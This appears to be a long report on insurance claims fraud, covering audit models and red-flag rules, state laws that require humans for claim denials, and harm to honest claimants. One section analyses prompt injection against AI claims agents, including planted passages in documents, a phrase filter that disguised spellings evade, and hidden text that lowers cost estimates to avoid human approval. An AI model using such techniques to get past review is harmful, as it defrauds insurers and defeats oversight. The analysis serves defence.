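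Bourgeon and Picard analyse another solution, which they call nitpicking. While looking for fraud, an investigator may find a reason to pay an honest claimant less, such as a missing receipt or an obscure clause. These savings make investigations profitable at a lower level of fraud. If investigations reduced payments to honest claimants by an average of 10%, the share of fraud in the €1,284 example would fall from 21.8% to 13.1%. In their model, the best contract for policyholders includes some nitpicking, because the benefit of less fraud outweighs the uncertainty about payment.

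That conclusion holds only because the insurer can't commit to investigating a set number of claims. Bourgeon and Picard find that an insurer that could commit should do the opposite and pay a bonus to honest claimants it investigates. A bonus would be hard to sustain in practice, since the insurer would save money by investigating fewer claims than it had announced and hiding the number.

Boyer applies the commitment problem to build-up, where everyone agrees that an accident happened but only the claimant knows how large the loss was. In the model, the insurer never checks claims up to a certain size and pays the same amount on all of them. It checks larger claims at random, and some people successfully exaggerate. The fixed payment could suit an insurer that wants to pay small claims without human review, but it ignores the size of the loss.

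### A rule built from red flags

Insurers rarely choose claims to investigate entirely at random. If they select claims by size, claimants can learn the limit and stay below it, as Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner point out in *Insurance Claims Fraud*. Most insurers look for red flags, a practice that Dionne and colleagues combined with the theory of costly state verification.

In the model, policyholders differ in the moral cost of lying, and those with a low enough cost file false claims. Every claim has a pattern of red flags, each either present or absent. Claimants can't control the pattern in the basic model.

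The insurer knows the share fᵢ of fraudulent claims and the share nᵢ of honest claims in which each pattern *i* appears. The higher the ratio fᵢ/nᵢ, the more suspicious the pattern. The probability that a claim with this pattern is fraudulent also depends on how common fraud is overall. It can be calculated with the formula for the share of a detector's alarms that are correct.

The insurer chooses how often to investigate each pattern to minimise the combined cost of investigations and of payments on frauds that it misses. Dionne and colleagues prove that the best policy is to investigate every claim whose pattern is more suspicious than a certain cutoff, and no others. A cutoff is also best when the insurer has a fixed budget for investigations, and the best level can differ between groups of policyholders.

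The cutoff is consistent with the earlier finding that random checks are cheaper than fixed ones, because claimants can't predict which flags their claims will raise. The insurer follows a fixed rule, but a person considering a false claim knows only that there is some chance of a suspicious pattern, so the investigation is random from that person's point of view.

### What the rule would have saved

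Dionne and colleagues applied the model to car theft and collision claims at the European insurer. Claims handlers had sent 857 files to the special investigation unit, and the researchers treated the 673 with established or suspected fraud as fraudulent. For comparison, they drew 1,000 files at random from claims that nobody had suspected.

A statistical analysis of the files identified 13 useful flags, among them duplicated bills, an unclear account of the accident, pressure for a quick settlement and cover bought shortly before the loss. Thirteen flags that can each be present or absent make 8,192 patterns. The researchers assumed that the flags were independent of each other within each group of claims, fraudulent and honest, and adjusted the sample to match the insurer's estimate of 8% fraud. They then calculated the cost of each possible cutoff:

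| Which claims the insurer investigates | Fraudulent claims investigated | Honest claims investigated | All claims investigated | Hit rate | Yearly cost per policyholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% | €61.60 |
| Those with at least one flag | 98% | 76% | 78% | 10% | €48.51 |
| Those above the best cutoff | 67% | 4% | 9.23% | 57.8% | €13.21 |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | none | €22.60 |

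The hit rate is the share of investigated claims that turn out to be fraudulent, and the yearly cost covers investigations and undetected fraud. Three-quarters of honest claims have at least one flag, so investigating every flagged claim would cost more than paying all claims without investigation.

Out of 1,000 claims, an insurer using the best rule investigates about 53 of the 80 fraudulent ones and 39 of the 920 honest ones. It pays the other 27 fraudulent claims because finding them would cost more than it would save. Müller and colleagues similarly find, in a model of build-up, that eliminating all fraud does not always minimise an insurer's costs. A claim at the cutoff has roughly a 22% chance of being fraudulent, which is again c/t. In the earlier model, c/t was the share of all claims that were fraudulent, but here it is the probability of fraud above which a claim is worth investigating.

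The insurer received about 500,000 claims in the period studied, and fraudulent ones cost it about €51 million. Under the best rule, it would spend €13 million on investigations and still pay €17 million to undetected fraudsters. It would therefore save about €21 million, or 41% of the cost of fraud.

The real saving would probably have been smaller, because the calculation uses an insurer that investigates nothing as its baseline, and this insurer already had an investigation unit. The calculation also assumes that investigators never make mistakes, and it leaves out the cost of finding the flags, which was high enough that Dionne and colleagues limited their comparison group to 1,000 files. Software that reads claim files could make finding the flags much cheaper today.

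Another weakness is that most of the evidence on fraud came from claims that handlers already suspected. Of the 1,000 supposedly clean files, 55 contained some indication of fraud. The researchers excluded these, so the model was not trained on the frauds that handlers were most likely to miss.

### Why some investigations should lose money

The €21 million also leaves out deterrence, since the researchers assumed for this calculation that investigations don't discourage anyone from cheating. If investigations do discourage cheating, the insurer should investigate some claims below the 22% cutoff, even though it will lose money on them.

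Suppose 1,000 claims share a pattern that indicates a 15% chance of fraud. Investigating them all costs €280,000 and saves €192,600 in payments, a net loss of €87,400. But if investigating them all also deters at least 69 other people from filing false claims that the insurer would have paid, the policy saves money overall. The deterred claims don't appear in the investigators' results, so a manager who judges the policy by its hit rate will think it has failed.

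For this reason, Dionne and colleagues argue that an insurer shouldn't run its investigation unit as a profit centre. They also advise against paying investigators the same bonus for every fraudster they catch, because investigators would then neglect groups of claims with lower hit rates. The bonus should be larger where success is less likely. If one group has a hit rate of 60% and another 20%, a bonus three times as large for the second gives investigators an equal reason to work on both.

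The size of the deterrent effect is unknown, and the insurer's files contain no measurement of it. Dionne and colleagues represent it by multiplying the fraud rate by (1 − *Q*)^γ, where *Q* is the chance that a fraudulent claim leads to an investigation and γ measures how strongly people respond. The figures in the table use γ = 0, which assumes no deterrence. With γ = 1 and the same cutoff, the number of false claims would fall by two-thirds and the yearly cost per policyholder from €13.21 to about €6. The response of would-be cheats therefore matters as much to the result as the accuracy of the flags.

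### When fraudsters remove the flags

Some fraudsters know what investigators look for. Dionne and colleagues extend the model to people who can "switch off" a flag, for example by preparing a clear account of the accident before they call. Suppose a flag would normally appear in a share α_f of fraudulent claims and α_n of honest ones. If every fraudster has the same chance *s* of being able to remove it, the flag still points towards fraud as long as

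(1 − s)α_f > α_n

A flag that appears in 30% of frauds and 5% of honest claims meets this condition until *s* reaches 83%. Red flags can therefore survive a good deal of manipulation, and a cutoff remains the best kind of rule. But a flag becomes less useful long before it stops being informative. If 8% of all claims are fraudulent, the figures for this flag are:

| Chance that a fraudster can remove the flag | Fraudulent share of claims with the flag |
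|---|---|
| 0% | 34% |
| 47% | 22% |
| 70% | 14% |
| 83% | 8% |
| 90% | 5% |

Once fraudsters can remove the flag 47% of the time, it no longer justifies a €280 investigation by itself, though it still can when combined with other flags. If they can remove it more than 83% of the time, the flag is more common in honest claims than in fraudulent ones. An insurer that still investigates because of it will mostly trouble people who didn't prepare their claims carefully.

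The calculation treats each flag separately, but a claimant who uses a language model to write the whole claim can avoid the flags for an unclear account, a changing story and a missing document all at once.

At the European insurer, only about 2% of fraudulent claims had no flags, compared with 24% of honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the claims without flags were fraudulent. If half of the fraudsters could remove all 13 flags, the fraudulent share of unflagged claims would rise to about 16%, and the share of frauds that the insurer investigates would fall from 67% to 33%. The fraudsters who could remove the flags would face no risk of investigation, which would give them a strong reason to file more claims.

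This example is too pessimistic about some of the flags. A language model can't change the date on which the policy began, the number of earlier accidents or the time between buying the car and insuring it. Claimants also have little control over alerts from outside organisations, which had the second-largest weight in the analysis. Alerts from experts had the largest weight, but they are less secure if the expert sees only photographs that the claimant supplied. An insurer that expects widespread use of AI should test groups of flags together, because each flag can look only slightly weaker on its own while fraudsters with good tools avoid all of them.

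### Preparing for the worst response

The same set of investigation rates can lead to more than one stable outcome. If claimants gain exactly as much from lying as from telling the truth, they might all be honest or all lie. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes the worst outcome for whoever sets the rates. Its main example is an American welfare programme, but the model also fits insurance claims of different sizes.

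In their small worked example, half the people are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. Anyone caught falsely claiming 2 pays 4. If *p* is the investigation rate for claims of 2, a person entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4p on average by lying and 1 by telling the truth. Everyone is honest when the rate is above 25%, and everyone claims 2 when it is below. At exactly 25%, the worst outcome is that everyone claims 2, which gives the payer a net benefit of 0.25, compared with almost 1.875 at a slightly higher rate. An insurer that calculates the lowest rate that should deter fraud would do well to add a margin.

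With more than two possible amounts, behaviour follows a threshold. Das and colleagues show that what matters is the value of the best available lie, after allowing for the risk of getting caught. People whose honest claim would pay more than this tell the truth, and people whose honest claim would pay less all lie. Suppose claims can be for €500, €1,000, €1,500 or €2,000, and a person caught lying loses the payment and another €500. The insurer could set its investigation rates so that the best lie is worth €1,200 or only €500:

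| Amount claimed | Rate if the best lie is worth €1,200 | Rate if the best lie is worth €500 |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0% | 0% |
| €1,000 | 0% | 33% |
| €1,500 | 15% | 50% |
| €2,000 | 32% | 60% |

At the rates in the middle column, people with losses of €500 and €1,000 exaggerate, while the others are honest. At the rates in the last column, nobody gains by lying, but the insurer must carry out far more investigations, nearly all of which would find nothing. In practice, the insurer would set these rates slightly higher, because people with €500 losses do equally well by lying or being honest. The best choice depends on how many people have small losses and how expensive investigations are. Das and colleagues give a fast method that compares a limited number of such thresholds to find rates as close to the best as the insurer likes.

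The best rates also depend on the goal. In their simulations, a payer that maximises its own benefit usually investigates more and tolerates less lying than one that maximises the benefit to everyone. This is because a false claim only moves money from the payer to the claimant, so the payer loses but the two together do not, whereas an investigation uses up resources. A regulator might therefore prefer fewer investigations than an insurer.

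A fixed number of investigators also leaves the insurer vulnerable to many people lying at once. Suppose the insurer can investigate 10% of claimants, and normally only 10% claim €2,000. It can investigate all of those claims, so nobody gains by falsely claiming that amount. But if everyone claims €2,000 at once, each person faces only a 10% chance of investigation, and lying becomes worthwhile. With the amounts in the table, everyone claiming €2,000 is a stable outcome unless the insurer can investigate more than 20% of claimants. Easy forgery makes this more plausible because many people can produce convincing claims at short notice.

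Das and colleagues prove that an insurer gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before setting its investigation rates, if investigations have a cost but no fixed limit and two other conditions hold. There must be so many claimants that no individual can affect the overall pattern of claims, and penalties must not rise faster than payments in percentage terms, so doubling the payment may at most double the penalty. Claimants respond only to the rates they finally face, so any outcome the insurer could achieve by waiting is also possible with rates fixed in advance. The proof no longer applies if the penalty rises faster than the payment, perhaps because large frauds lead to prosecution and small ones don't.

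This result assumes the insurer already knows how common each size of loss is. If it doesn't, or if the pattern changes, it can use another method from Das and colleagues, which tries different rates over many rounds and eventually does almost as well, on average, as the best fixed rates chosen in hindsight. So an insurer should still revise its rates as it learns about claims, even though reacting to each new batch may bring no benefit.

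The model leaves out much of what makes insurance difficult. It assumes that investigations are always accurate, that there are no red flags, and that everyone who would gain from lying does so. Das and colleagues list inaccurate investigations and small numbers of claimants among their unsolved problems. Their work is therefore more useful for finding weak points in a policy than for setting exact investigation rates.

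### Investigating claims that look clean

Under a strict cutoff, a fraudster who can remove enough flags avoids investigation, and the insurer never finds out how many have done so. The insurer can address both problems by investigating a small random sample of the claims it would otherwise pay. The researchers in the European study found the 55 doubtful files only because they had drawn 1,000 unsuspected claims at random.

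Suppose half of that insurer's fraudsters started removing all their flags. The investigation unit would catch half as many frauds, which managers could easily mistake for a fall in fraud. A random sample of the claims paid without investigation would reveal the problem, because the fraudulent share of those claims would rise from 2.9% to 5.7%. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to detect this change and would cost €280,000, a little over 1% of the €21 million that the best rule was supposed to save.

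Di Porto's work on tax enforcement offers a partial alternative to random sampling. It estimates Italian tax evasion using only non-random audits. The method relies on a model of how auditors and taxpayers respond to each other, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the model's. Investigating a random sample of claims requires no such model, but it still misses any forgery that deceives the investigators.

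Random investigations also improve fraud scores, because they provide examples of frauds that looked honest and of honest claims with several flags.

A small random sample does little to deter people who make a single claim, because a 2% chance of investigation is far below the 72% needed to make cheating unprofitable in the earlier example with a €500 penalty. It matters much more to a clinic or fraud ring that files many false claims. If 100 of them raise no flags, there is still an 87% chance that the insurer will investigate at least one.

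The insurer can give some clean claims a higher chance of selection than others. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) find that when an auditor can check only a fixed number of people, the best policy includes random audits aimed at particular reports. An insurer might sample large claims and frequent claimants more heavily, as long as every claim has some chance of selection and the insurer allows for the unequal chances when it estimates total fraud. For small claims, it could first ask the issuer to confirm the document, and pay for the €280 investigation only if the issuer has no record of it.

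## Limiting what a deceived claims agent can pay

Detectors miss some manipulated documents, and insurers investigate only a small share of claims, so a claims agent will sometimes act on a false or planted statement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, including prompt injection. An insurer can limit the loss from such mistakes by restricting what the agent can do and requiring a person to approve certain recommendations.

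### Guidewire's guidance

Insurers use Guidewire's software to manage policies and claims, and can build their own AI agents on it. Guidewire's *Securing a Claim Summarization Agent* calls claim summarisation the "highest-risk pattern on the platform", because the agent has to read demand letters, medical reports and other documents from outsiders.

Guidewire provides some of the protection itself. By default, an agent can't use any tools, which are functions such as looking up a policy or changing a record. If a safety filter fails, the platform blocks requests. The platform also checks for known attack patterns, but Guidewire treats a match only as a signal for the insurer to review. It leaves active defence to the insurer's developers.

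The software first marks outside text as untrusted by wrapping every document in tags. The standing instructions tell the model to read anything between the tags but never follow it as an order. The software also removes any copy of the tags from the document, because a claimant could otherwise use them to fake the end of the document and add text that appears to come from the insurer. These steps make plain commands less likely to work. They don't stop a false statement about how a pipe failed, because the model is supposed to read such statements. The software also removes only its own tags, so a document can still imitate another kind of record, such as the result of a coverage check.

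A filter then searches the documents for phrases common in attacks. When it finds a match, Guidewire's sample code logs the attack as "neutralized" but still sends the passage to the model, and the rule for human approval doesn't take the warning into account. The filter also misses both disguised spellings given as examples in a code comment, because it replaces the disguising characters with spaces, which break up the word it is searching for. Sending every file with a match to a person would be safer.

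Typed inputs restrict what enters the system. The claim number must fit the insurer's format, and each document must have one of four labels (demand letter, medical report, adjuster's note or upload) and stay under a maximum length. These checks block requests unrelated to a claim, but they don't restrict the content of a correctly labelled document, such as a plumber's report.

Giving the agent few tools protects the insurer even when a document completely deceives the model. A summariser that can only read can't send money or change a bank account, though a false summary can still mislead the person who makes the payment. Guidewire recommends checking permissions before every use of a tool and requiring human approval for any tool that writes or deletes records.

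Guidewire also recommends citing a source for each fact in a summary, so that software can check it. It suggests blocking summaries that score below about 70% for accuracy and adding a caveat to those that score between about 70% and 90%. The facts in its sample are premium amounts, coverage status, policy changes and dates, most of which an insurer can compare with its own records. That comparison would expose a summary that misstates the policy, but the insurer has no record of its own that shows why a joint under a sink failed.

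The agent must also wait for human approval if it recommends a settlement or estimates that the claim could cost more than a set threshold. The first condition works well as long as the software pays only when the agent recommends settling. The second is weaker because the estimate comes from the model, and a hidden passage could lower it. An agent might then close an inquiry into a $40,000 claim without approval because it estimated the cost at $400. Developers can avoid this by comparing the threshold with the amount claimed instead of the model's estimate.

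Under these rules, even a $50 settlement would wait for a person, so an insurer that wants straight-through payment needs other ways to limit its losses.

### Leaving the payment to fixed rules

An insurer can limit the model to extracting facts and have an ordinary program calculate the payment. For the flooded kitchen, the model would fill in a short form with the date, the prices of the floor and the pipe, and a cause from a closed list (sudden, gradual or unknown). The program would then look up the policy, apply the exclusion, subtract the $250 deductible and send the money to the account already on file. A hidden instruction to pay $50,000, waive the deductible or use a different account would have no effect, because the form has no field for any of these.

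The homeowner whose pipe had dripped for months could still get $1,750 if the model entered "sudden" instead of "gradual". Some models, such as the Claude Sonnet model that Watson and colleagues tested, resist orders to override their task much better than they resist false corrections. With a model like that, fixed rules mostly block attacks that would have failed anyway. They are still worth having because they cap the damage if an override succeeds and prevent arithmetic mistakes.

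The insurer can strengthen this design by controlling which document may supply which fact. If the model reads each document in a separate request, as in the prototype by Lieberthal and colleagues, a passage in the plumber's report can't change the total the model reads from the invoice. The bank account can come from the insurer's records, and a price table can cap the cost of the floor. The plumber's report may be the only source for the cause of the leak, so the insurer could have an adjuster read the report whenever a payment above, say, $1,000 depends on the stated cause. An adjuster would also have to handle claims that don't fit the form, such as a pipe that dripped for a while and then burst.

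### Payment limits and repeated attempts

Suppose an insurer receives a million small claims a year and lets its agent pay up to $500 without human review. If *N* is the number of claims, *a* the share that claimants manipulate, *s* the share of those attempts that succeed and *L* the amount lost each time, the yearly loss is

N × a × s × L

The table compares an early period, when few people try to deceive the agent, with a later one, when word has spread. It assumes that every successful attempt yields the full limit.

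| Period | Claims manipulated | Successful attempts | Loss with a $500 limit | Loss with a $250 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 (0.1%) | 50 (5%) | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| After word spreads | 20,000 (2%) | 3,000 (15%) | $1,500,000 | $750,000 |

The loss grows 60-fold although the limit stays the same. To bring the loss back to $25,000, the insurer would have to cut the limit to about $8.

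The 5% and 15% success rates are invented, but success could rise that much without most claimants becoming more skilled. Suppose one manipulator in six copied a proven attack that works 67% of the time, as replayed attacks did in Jain and colleagues' experiment. If the others still succeeded 5% of the time, the average success rate would be about 15%.

A $500 limit on each claim doesn't limit the number of attempts, so yearly losses could reach $500 million if every claim were a successful attack. A claimant can also get around the limit by splitting a $1,500 loss into three claims. The insurer therefore also needs to limit total payments to any one policy, address or bank account, which would force a fraud ring to find more identities. A clinic with hundreds of honest patients would need a higher limit, perhaps based on its own past claims.

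A daily ceiling on all automatic payments would catch only sudden waves of fraud. If the average payment is $200, this insurer pays about $548,000 a day. Spread over a year, the $1.5 million loss adds roughly $4,100 a day, less than 1%, so it would not push payments past a ceiling set 20% above normal. Allianz reports that spoiled-food claims surge during natural disasters, so honest claims might reach the ceiling when customers most need quick payment.

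Stanford University IT's *Best practices* recommends rate limits, batching, rollback plans and human approval of spending for AI agents. An insurer could hold payments for a few hours and send them in batches, giving software time to compare the claims. It might find 40 reports with the same hidden passage. Rollback is less dependable, because a fraudster can empty the account before the insurer asks for the money back.

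### What the reviewer sees

Human approval stops a manipulation only if the reviewer has information that the manipulation hasn't affected. In Guidewire's sample, the record awaiting approval contains the agent's summary, recommended action and cost estimate, and the guidance doesn't require the reviewer to open the documents. In Allianz's Project Nemo, the person who decides on payment also gets an agent's summary. If a manipulation has made the software record a sudden leak, the summary will describe one, and an adjuster who reads only the summary has no reason to object.

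An adjuster who opened the plumber's one-page report would notice the problem within a minute, because the visible text still describes months of dripping. The insurer can make the problem easier to spot by showing the agent's cited sentence on an image of the original page, with its author's name. It could also ask reviewers to record the cause of the loss before they see the agent's answer. Neither step would expose a forged invoice, which looks just as convincing in the original.

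Insurers don't appear to publish how often their reviewers overturn the software's recommendations. Allianz probably could publish this, since it has dashboards that compare the software's output with claim outcomes, and it trains employees to challenge the recommendations. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to refuse over 300,000 claims in two months, reviewing each for an average of 1.2 seconds. Cigna disputed the account.

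Experts can also follow wrong advice when they have the original evidence in front of them. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from an AI program. The most experienced group gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The study was small, and rating a mammogram is much harder than noticing that a plumber wrote "months", but the results suggest that a human reviewer won't reliably catch an AI's mistakes.

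Even if insurers published overturn rates, they would be hard to interpret. If reviewers overturn 1% of recommendations, either the software is nearly always right or the reviewers aren't reading the files. An insurer can find out which by adding test claims with deliberately wrong summaries to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Reviewing every claim may also cost more than the manipulation does. At five minutes a claim and $30 an hour, a million reviews would cost $2.5 million, compared with the $1.5 million loss in the worse scenario. The reviews could still be worth the money because they would also catch honest mistakes and other kinds of fraud. But the expense gives insurers a reason to have staff review only certain claims.

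### Laws that require a person for refusals

Several American states now require a human to make certain health insurance decisions, but these are almost always refusals. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024), a health plan's staff can approve a doctor's request for treatment, but only a licensed clinician can deny or modify it on grounds of medical necessity. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) confirms that software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds.

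In 2025 the Texas Legislature passed a stricter rule that bars automated systems from making such a refusal "wholly or partly". The rule does not restrict their use for fraud detection or administrative support. Dankwa's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions* lists laws from the same year in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska, and Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials* adds Connecticut.

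Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more laws, and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes four of them in detail. The table covers six of the seven, along with California and Texas.

| State | Year passed | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2024 | Denying, delaying or modifying care |
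| Texas | 2025 | Refusing care, with no automated system taking part in the decision |
| Colorado | 2026 | Denying care as medically unnecessary |
| Georgia | 2026 | Refusing care, after a review that includes a clinician |
| Illinois | 2026 | Paying a bill at a lower code than the clinic submitted |
| Iowa | 2026 | Denying or downgrading a request, though software may do the initial review |
| Utah | 2026 | Refusing a request, using independent medical judgment |
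| Washington | 2026 | Denying a request as medically unnecessary |

None of these eight laws requires a person to approve anything, with the possible exception of Alabama's, which Becker's describes as applying to coverage decisions in general. But Becker's describes Georgia's law just as broadly, and the National Law Review's fuller account shows that Georgia's requirement applies only to refusals.

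From 2028, the Illinois law will require a person to make or review any decision by an insurer to lower a billing code, but the insurer can pay an inflated code on a manipulated bill with no human involved.

*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, notes that most of these laws cover only judgements of medical necessity, not decisions about whether a policy excludes the treatment. They also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs.

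These health insurance laws don't cover home, car or pet claims, though some legislators have tried to extend the idea. A Florida bill, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (Florida Senate, 2026), would have required a qualified person to make any decision to deny or reduce a claim, but it died in committee in March 2026. A New Jersey bill would ban AI from making the final decision to deny home, car and flood claims, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). Neither bill would have required human review of approvals.

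### Company policies

Many insurers make the same distinction voluntarily. In June 2025, 58 American health insurers pledged that medical professionals would review all clinical denials, according to *Electronic prior authorization industry commitments finalized proposed rulemaking* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. HealthLeaders reports that they agreed to use AI only to speed up approvals.

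The pledge also includes a speed target. *Health Plans Take Action to Simplify Prior Authorization*, from the insurers' trade association AHIP, says that in 2027 at least 80% of electronic approvals with complete clinical documents will come in real time. AJMC (2026) notes that this doesn't mean insurers will instantly approve 80% of all requests. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* objects that "real time" has no clear definition and that the target rewards speed over careful review. Its concern is for patients, but a fast route for complete paperwork would also help a clinic that uses AI to fabricate missing pages.

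In Project Nemo, Allianz sends potential refusals to experienced handlers. Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers* says that, for its automated pet insurance in Germany, staff regularly check samples and a person takes over whenever a customer complains.

Lemonade's policy is less clear. In 2021 the company wrote that it never uses AI to decline claims automatically. KTVZ, an American broadcaster, pointed out that Lemonade's 2020 stock market filing described its claims program, AI Jim, as handling about a third of claims to completion and declining some of them. Lemonade has more recently also described the program as declining claims.

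### Why refusals get more protection

A wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, which it already has a reason to protect, but a wrong refusal can leave a sick person without treatment, and a later payment may not undo the harm. KFF adds that decisions about care often depend on a patient's circumstances, which an algorithm may not fully account for.

Past disputes also influenced the laws. KFF Health News links public concern to reports of algorithms that rapidly denied claims with little apparent human review. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* mentions lawsuits and research connecting AI-aided review with higher denial rates. KFF also describes a federal case in which the US Department of Labor accused a claims administrator of automatically refusing claims in bulk without considering each patient's medical needs. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients.

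Requiring a person to review refusals also adds a cost that payments don't have. Suppose a clinician's review costs $25 and the claim is for $250. An insurer that considers only its immediate costs will order the review only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the claim is invalid. Paying the other claims without review spares honest patients many small disputes, but it also lets some false claims through.

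### Checking claims after payment

A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim can appeal, but a claimant who is overpaid has no reason to complain. The state laws do little to catch overpayments. California requires health insurers to review their software's performance and outcomes periodically, which could include approvals, and the Texas insurance commissioner can audit the software at any time. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of denials made with the help of AI, but the published summaries mention no such requirement for approvals. None of these rules requires anyone to recheck a particular claim that the insurer has paid.

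Whether a wrongly approved claim gets reviewed therefore depends mostly on the insurer's own checks. Allianz doesn't state how many pet claims its staff sample. In the example of a million claims, rereading the original documents for a random 1% would cost $25,000 at $2.50 each, far less than fully investigating the same claims. If 50 manipulations succeeded in the year, the sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. If 3,000 succeeded, it would include about 30, which should be enough for staff to notice that a method is spreading, provided they read the original pages and not the agent's summaries.

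## How suspicion falls on honest claimants

When a check wrongly marks an honest claim as suspect, the insurer pays for an investigation. The claimant waits longer for repairs, has to share private records, and in bad cases gets a fraud record that other companies can see. The audit models include the insurer's costs but not these harms to the claimant.

### From a flag to a fraud record

An insurer usually first responds to a flagged claim by holding the payment and asking for more evidence. Debevoise advises insurers to require several photographs of the damage from different angles and distances, an object in the picture to show scale, and the original image files. A homeowner with a water-damaged kitchen can supply all this in a few minutes while the damage is still there, but not after throwing the floor away.

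Insurers' requests for information can become more intrusive. Insurance News' *AFCA lets insurer put brake on claim, but overturns fraud finding* describes a dispute over a damaged Audi, in which the insurer QBE wanted a company director's bank and telephone records. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an ombudsman, found too little evidence of fraud and told QBE to reopen the claim. But it let QBE wait until the director handed over the records, which were relevant to a possible financial motive.

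Other claimants have to pay for expert evidence. Insurance News' *Ombudsman rejects ‘implausible’ fake crash allegation* reports that the insurer IAG accused a BMW owner of staging a crash in January 2024, partly because the car's data recorder showed its last impact in October 2023. The owner hired a forensic engineer, who explained that these recorders can fall out of sync when a car stands unused. Parking tickets from November 2023 showed that the car still ran after the supposed earlier crash. AFCA told IAG to pay.

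An engineer's fee makes sense for a car insured for $175,000, but on a $250 claim for spoiled food, ten hours of paperwork at $30 an hour costs more than the claim is worth. An honest person may then accept a lower offer or give up, which looks the same to the insurer as a fraudster backing out. If the insurer counts withdrawn claims as prevented fraud, its fraud-prevention figures improve each time an honest person gives up.

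The consequences are heavier if the insurer decides that the claim is fraudulent. In a British case, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6017072*, U K Insurance (UKI) formally raised its concerns with a customer on 27 March 2025. Three months later it refused the claim, cancelled the policy, kept the premium and passed details to fraud prevention agencies. The ombudsman's investigator sided with UKI, so the customer may have been at fault, but an honest customer who couldn't satisfy the insurer would face the same steps.

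A fraud record can do more harm than the refusal of the claim. Two other UKI customers discovered theirs when a lender turned down their mortgage application, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's 2022 decision *DRN-3332271*. They had claimed for a stolen laptop, and the dates stored in two photographs suggested that the pictures were taken after the theft. UKI based its fraud finding on those dates alone. The ombudsman pointed out that stored dates can be wrong if a phone's settings are wrong, and can change when the owner downloads pictures from online storage. The dates justified further questions but not a finding of fraud. UKI had to remove the record and pay £300, though by then the couple no longer cared about the laptop claim.

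Published decisions can't show how often this happens, because they cover only people who persisted with a complaint. The British ombudsman judges whether the insurer acted fairly, not whether there was fraud, so a successful complaint doesn't prove that the claimant was honest.

### How many honest people a good rule catches

The best rule that Dionne and colleagues found for a European car insurer flags 67% of fraudulent claims and about 4% of honest ones for investigation, which is accurate by the standards of the field. The table applies those two rates to 500,000 claims, roughly the number that insurer received, at different levels of fraud.

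| Fraudulent share of claims | Fraudulent claims investigated | Honest claims investigated | Investigations that find fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 26,800 | 18,400 | 59% |
| 4% | 13,400 | 19,200 | 41% |
| 2% | 6,700 | 19,600 | 25% |
| 0.5% | 1,700 | 19,900 | 8% |

Most claimants are honest in every row, so the number of honest people investigated hardly changes, but the amount of fraud the insurer finds varies. At a fraud rate of 2%, three out of four investigations are of people who did nothing wrong.

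An insurer that knew its fraud rate was 2% would use a stricter cutoff and investigate fewer people. But insurers rarely know the rate, and the industry's usual figure of 10% is an old guess. An insurer that overestimates fraud will investigate too many honest customers. When few of those investigations find fraud, it can easily blame clever fraudsters unless it also checks a random sample of claims.

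The table also assumes that investigators are always right. If they wrongly rejected one in 20 of the honest claims they examined, 920 honest claimants in the first row would lose their payment.

### Honest claims that look suspicious

Honest people don't run equal risks of a false positive. Some have habits or circumstances that resemble what fraudsters do.

A clear example is the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5955441*, from early 2026. A woman whose apartment had a water leak sent her insurer, Protector, quotes for repairs to the sink and kitchen. She had copied them from a builder's messages into a Word document because, she said, the original format didn't look right. Protector treated the documents as fraudulent and refused that part of the claim. She sent screenshots of her conversation with the builder and the builder's contact details. Protector didn't appear to dispute that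 the work and prices were the same in both versions, and there was no evidence that it had tried to contact the builder.

File forensics would also have flagged those quotes, correctly, as files the builder hadn't made. The mistake was to conclude from this that the claim was false.

Insurers could easily make the same mistake with text written by AI. Suppose 8% of claims are fraudulent, and 60% of fraudulent claimants and 30% of honest ones use a language model to write their claims. Even if a detector identified AI text perfectly, only 15% of the claims it flagged would be fraudulent. That is below the 22% at which a €280 investigation pays for itself at the European insurer. The honest 85% would include many people who used a model to translate their claims or correct their grammar.

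Real detectors also make mistakes, which can fall heavily on people writing in a second language. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, compared with about 5% of essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors measure how predictable each word is, and writers with small vocabularies tend to choose predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged about 12% of them, so they flagged the unaided essays more often than the ones ChatGPT had edited.

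This bias can be avoided. In 2024 Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on essays from a graduate admissions test and found no disadvantage for non-native speakers. Neither study used insurance claims, and both language models and detectors have changed since, so an insurer would have to test a detector on claims from its own honest customers, including those who write in a second language.

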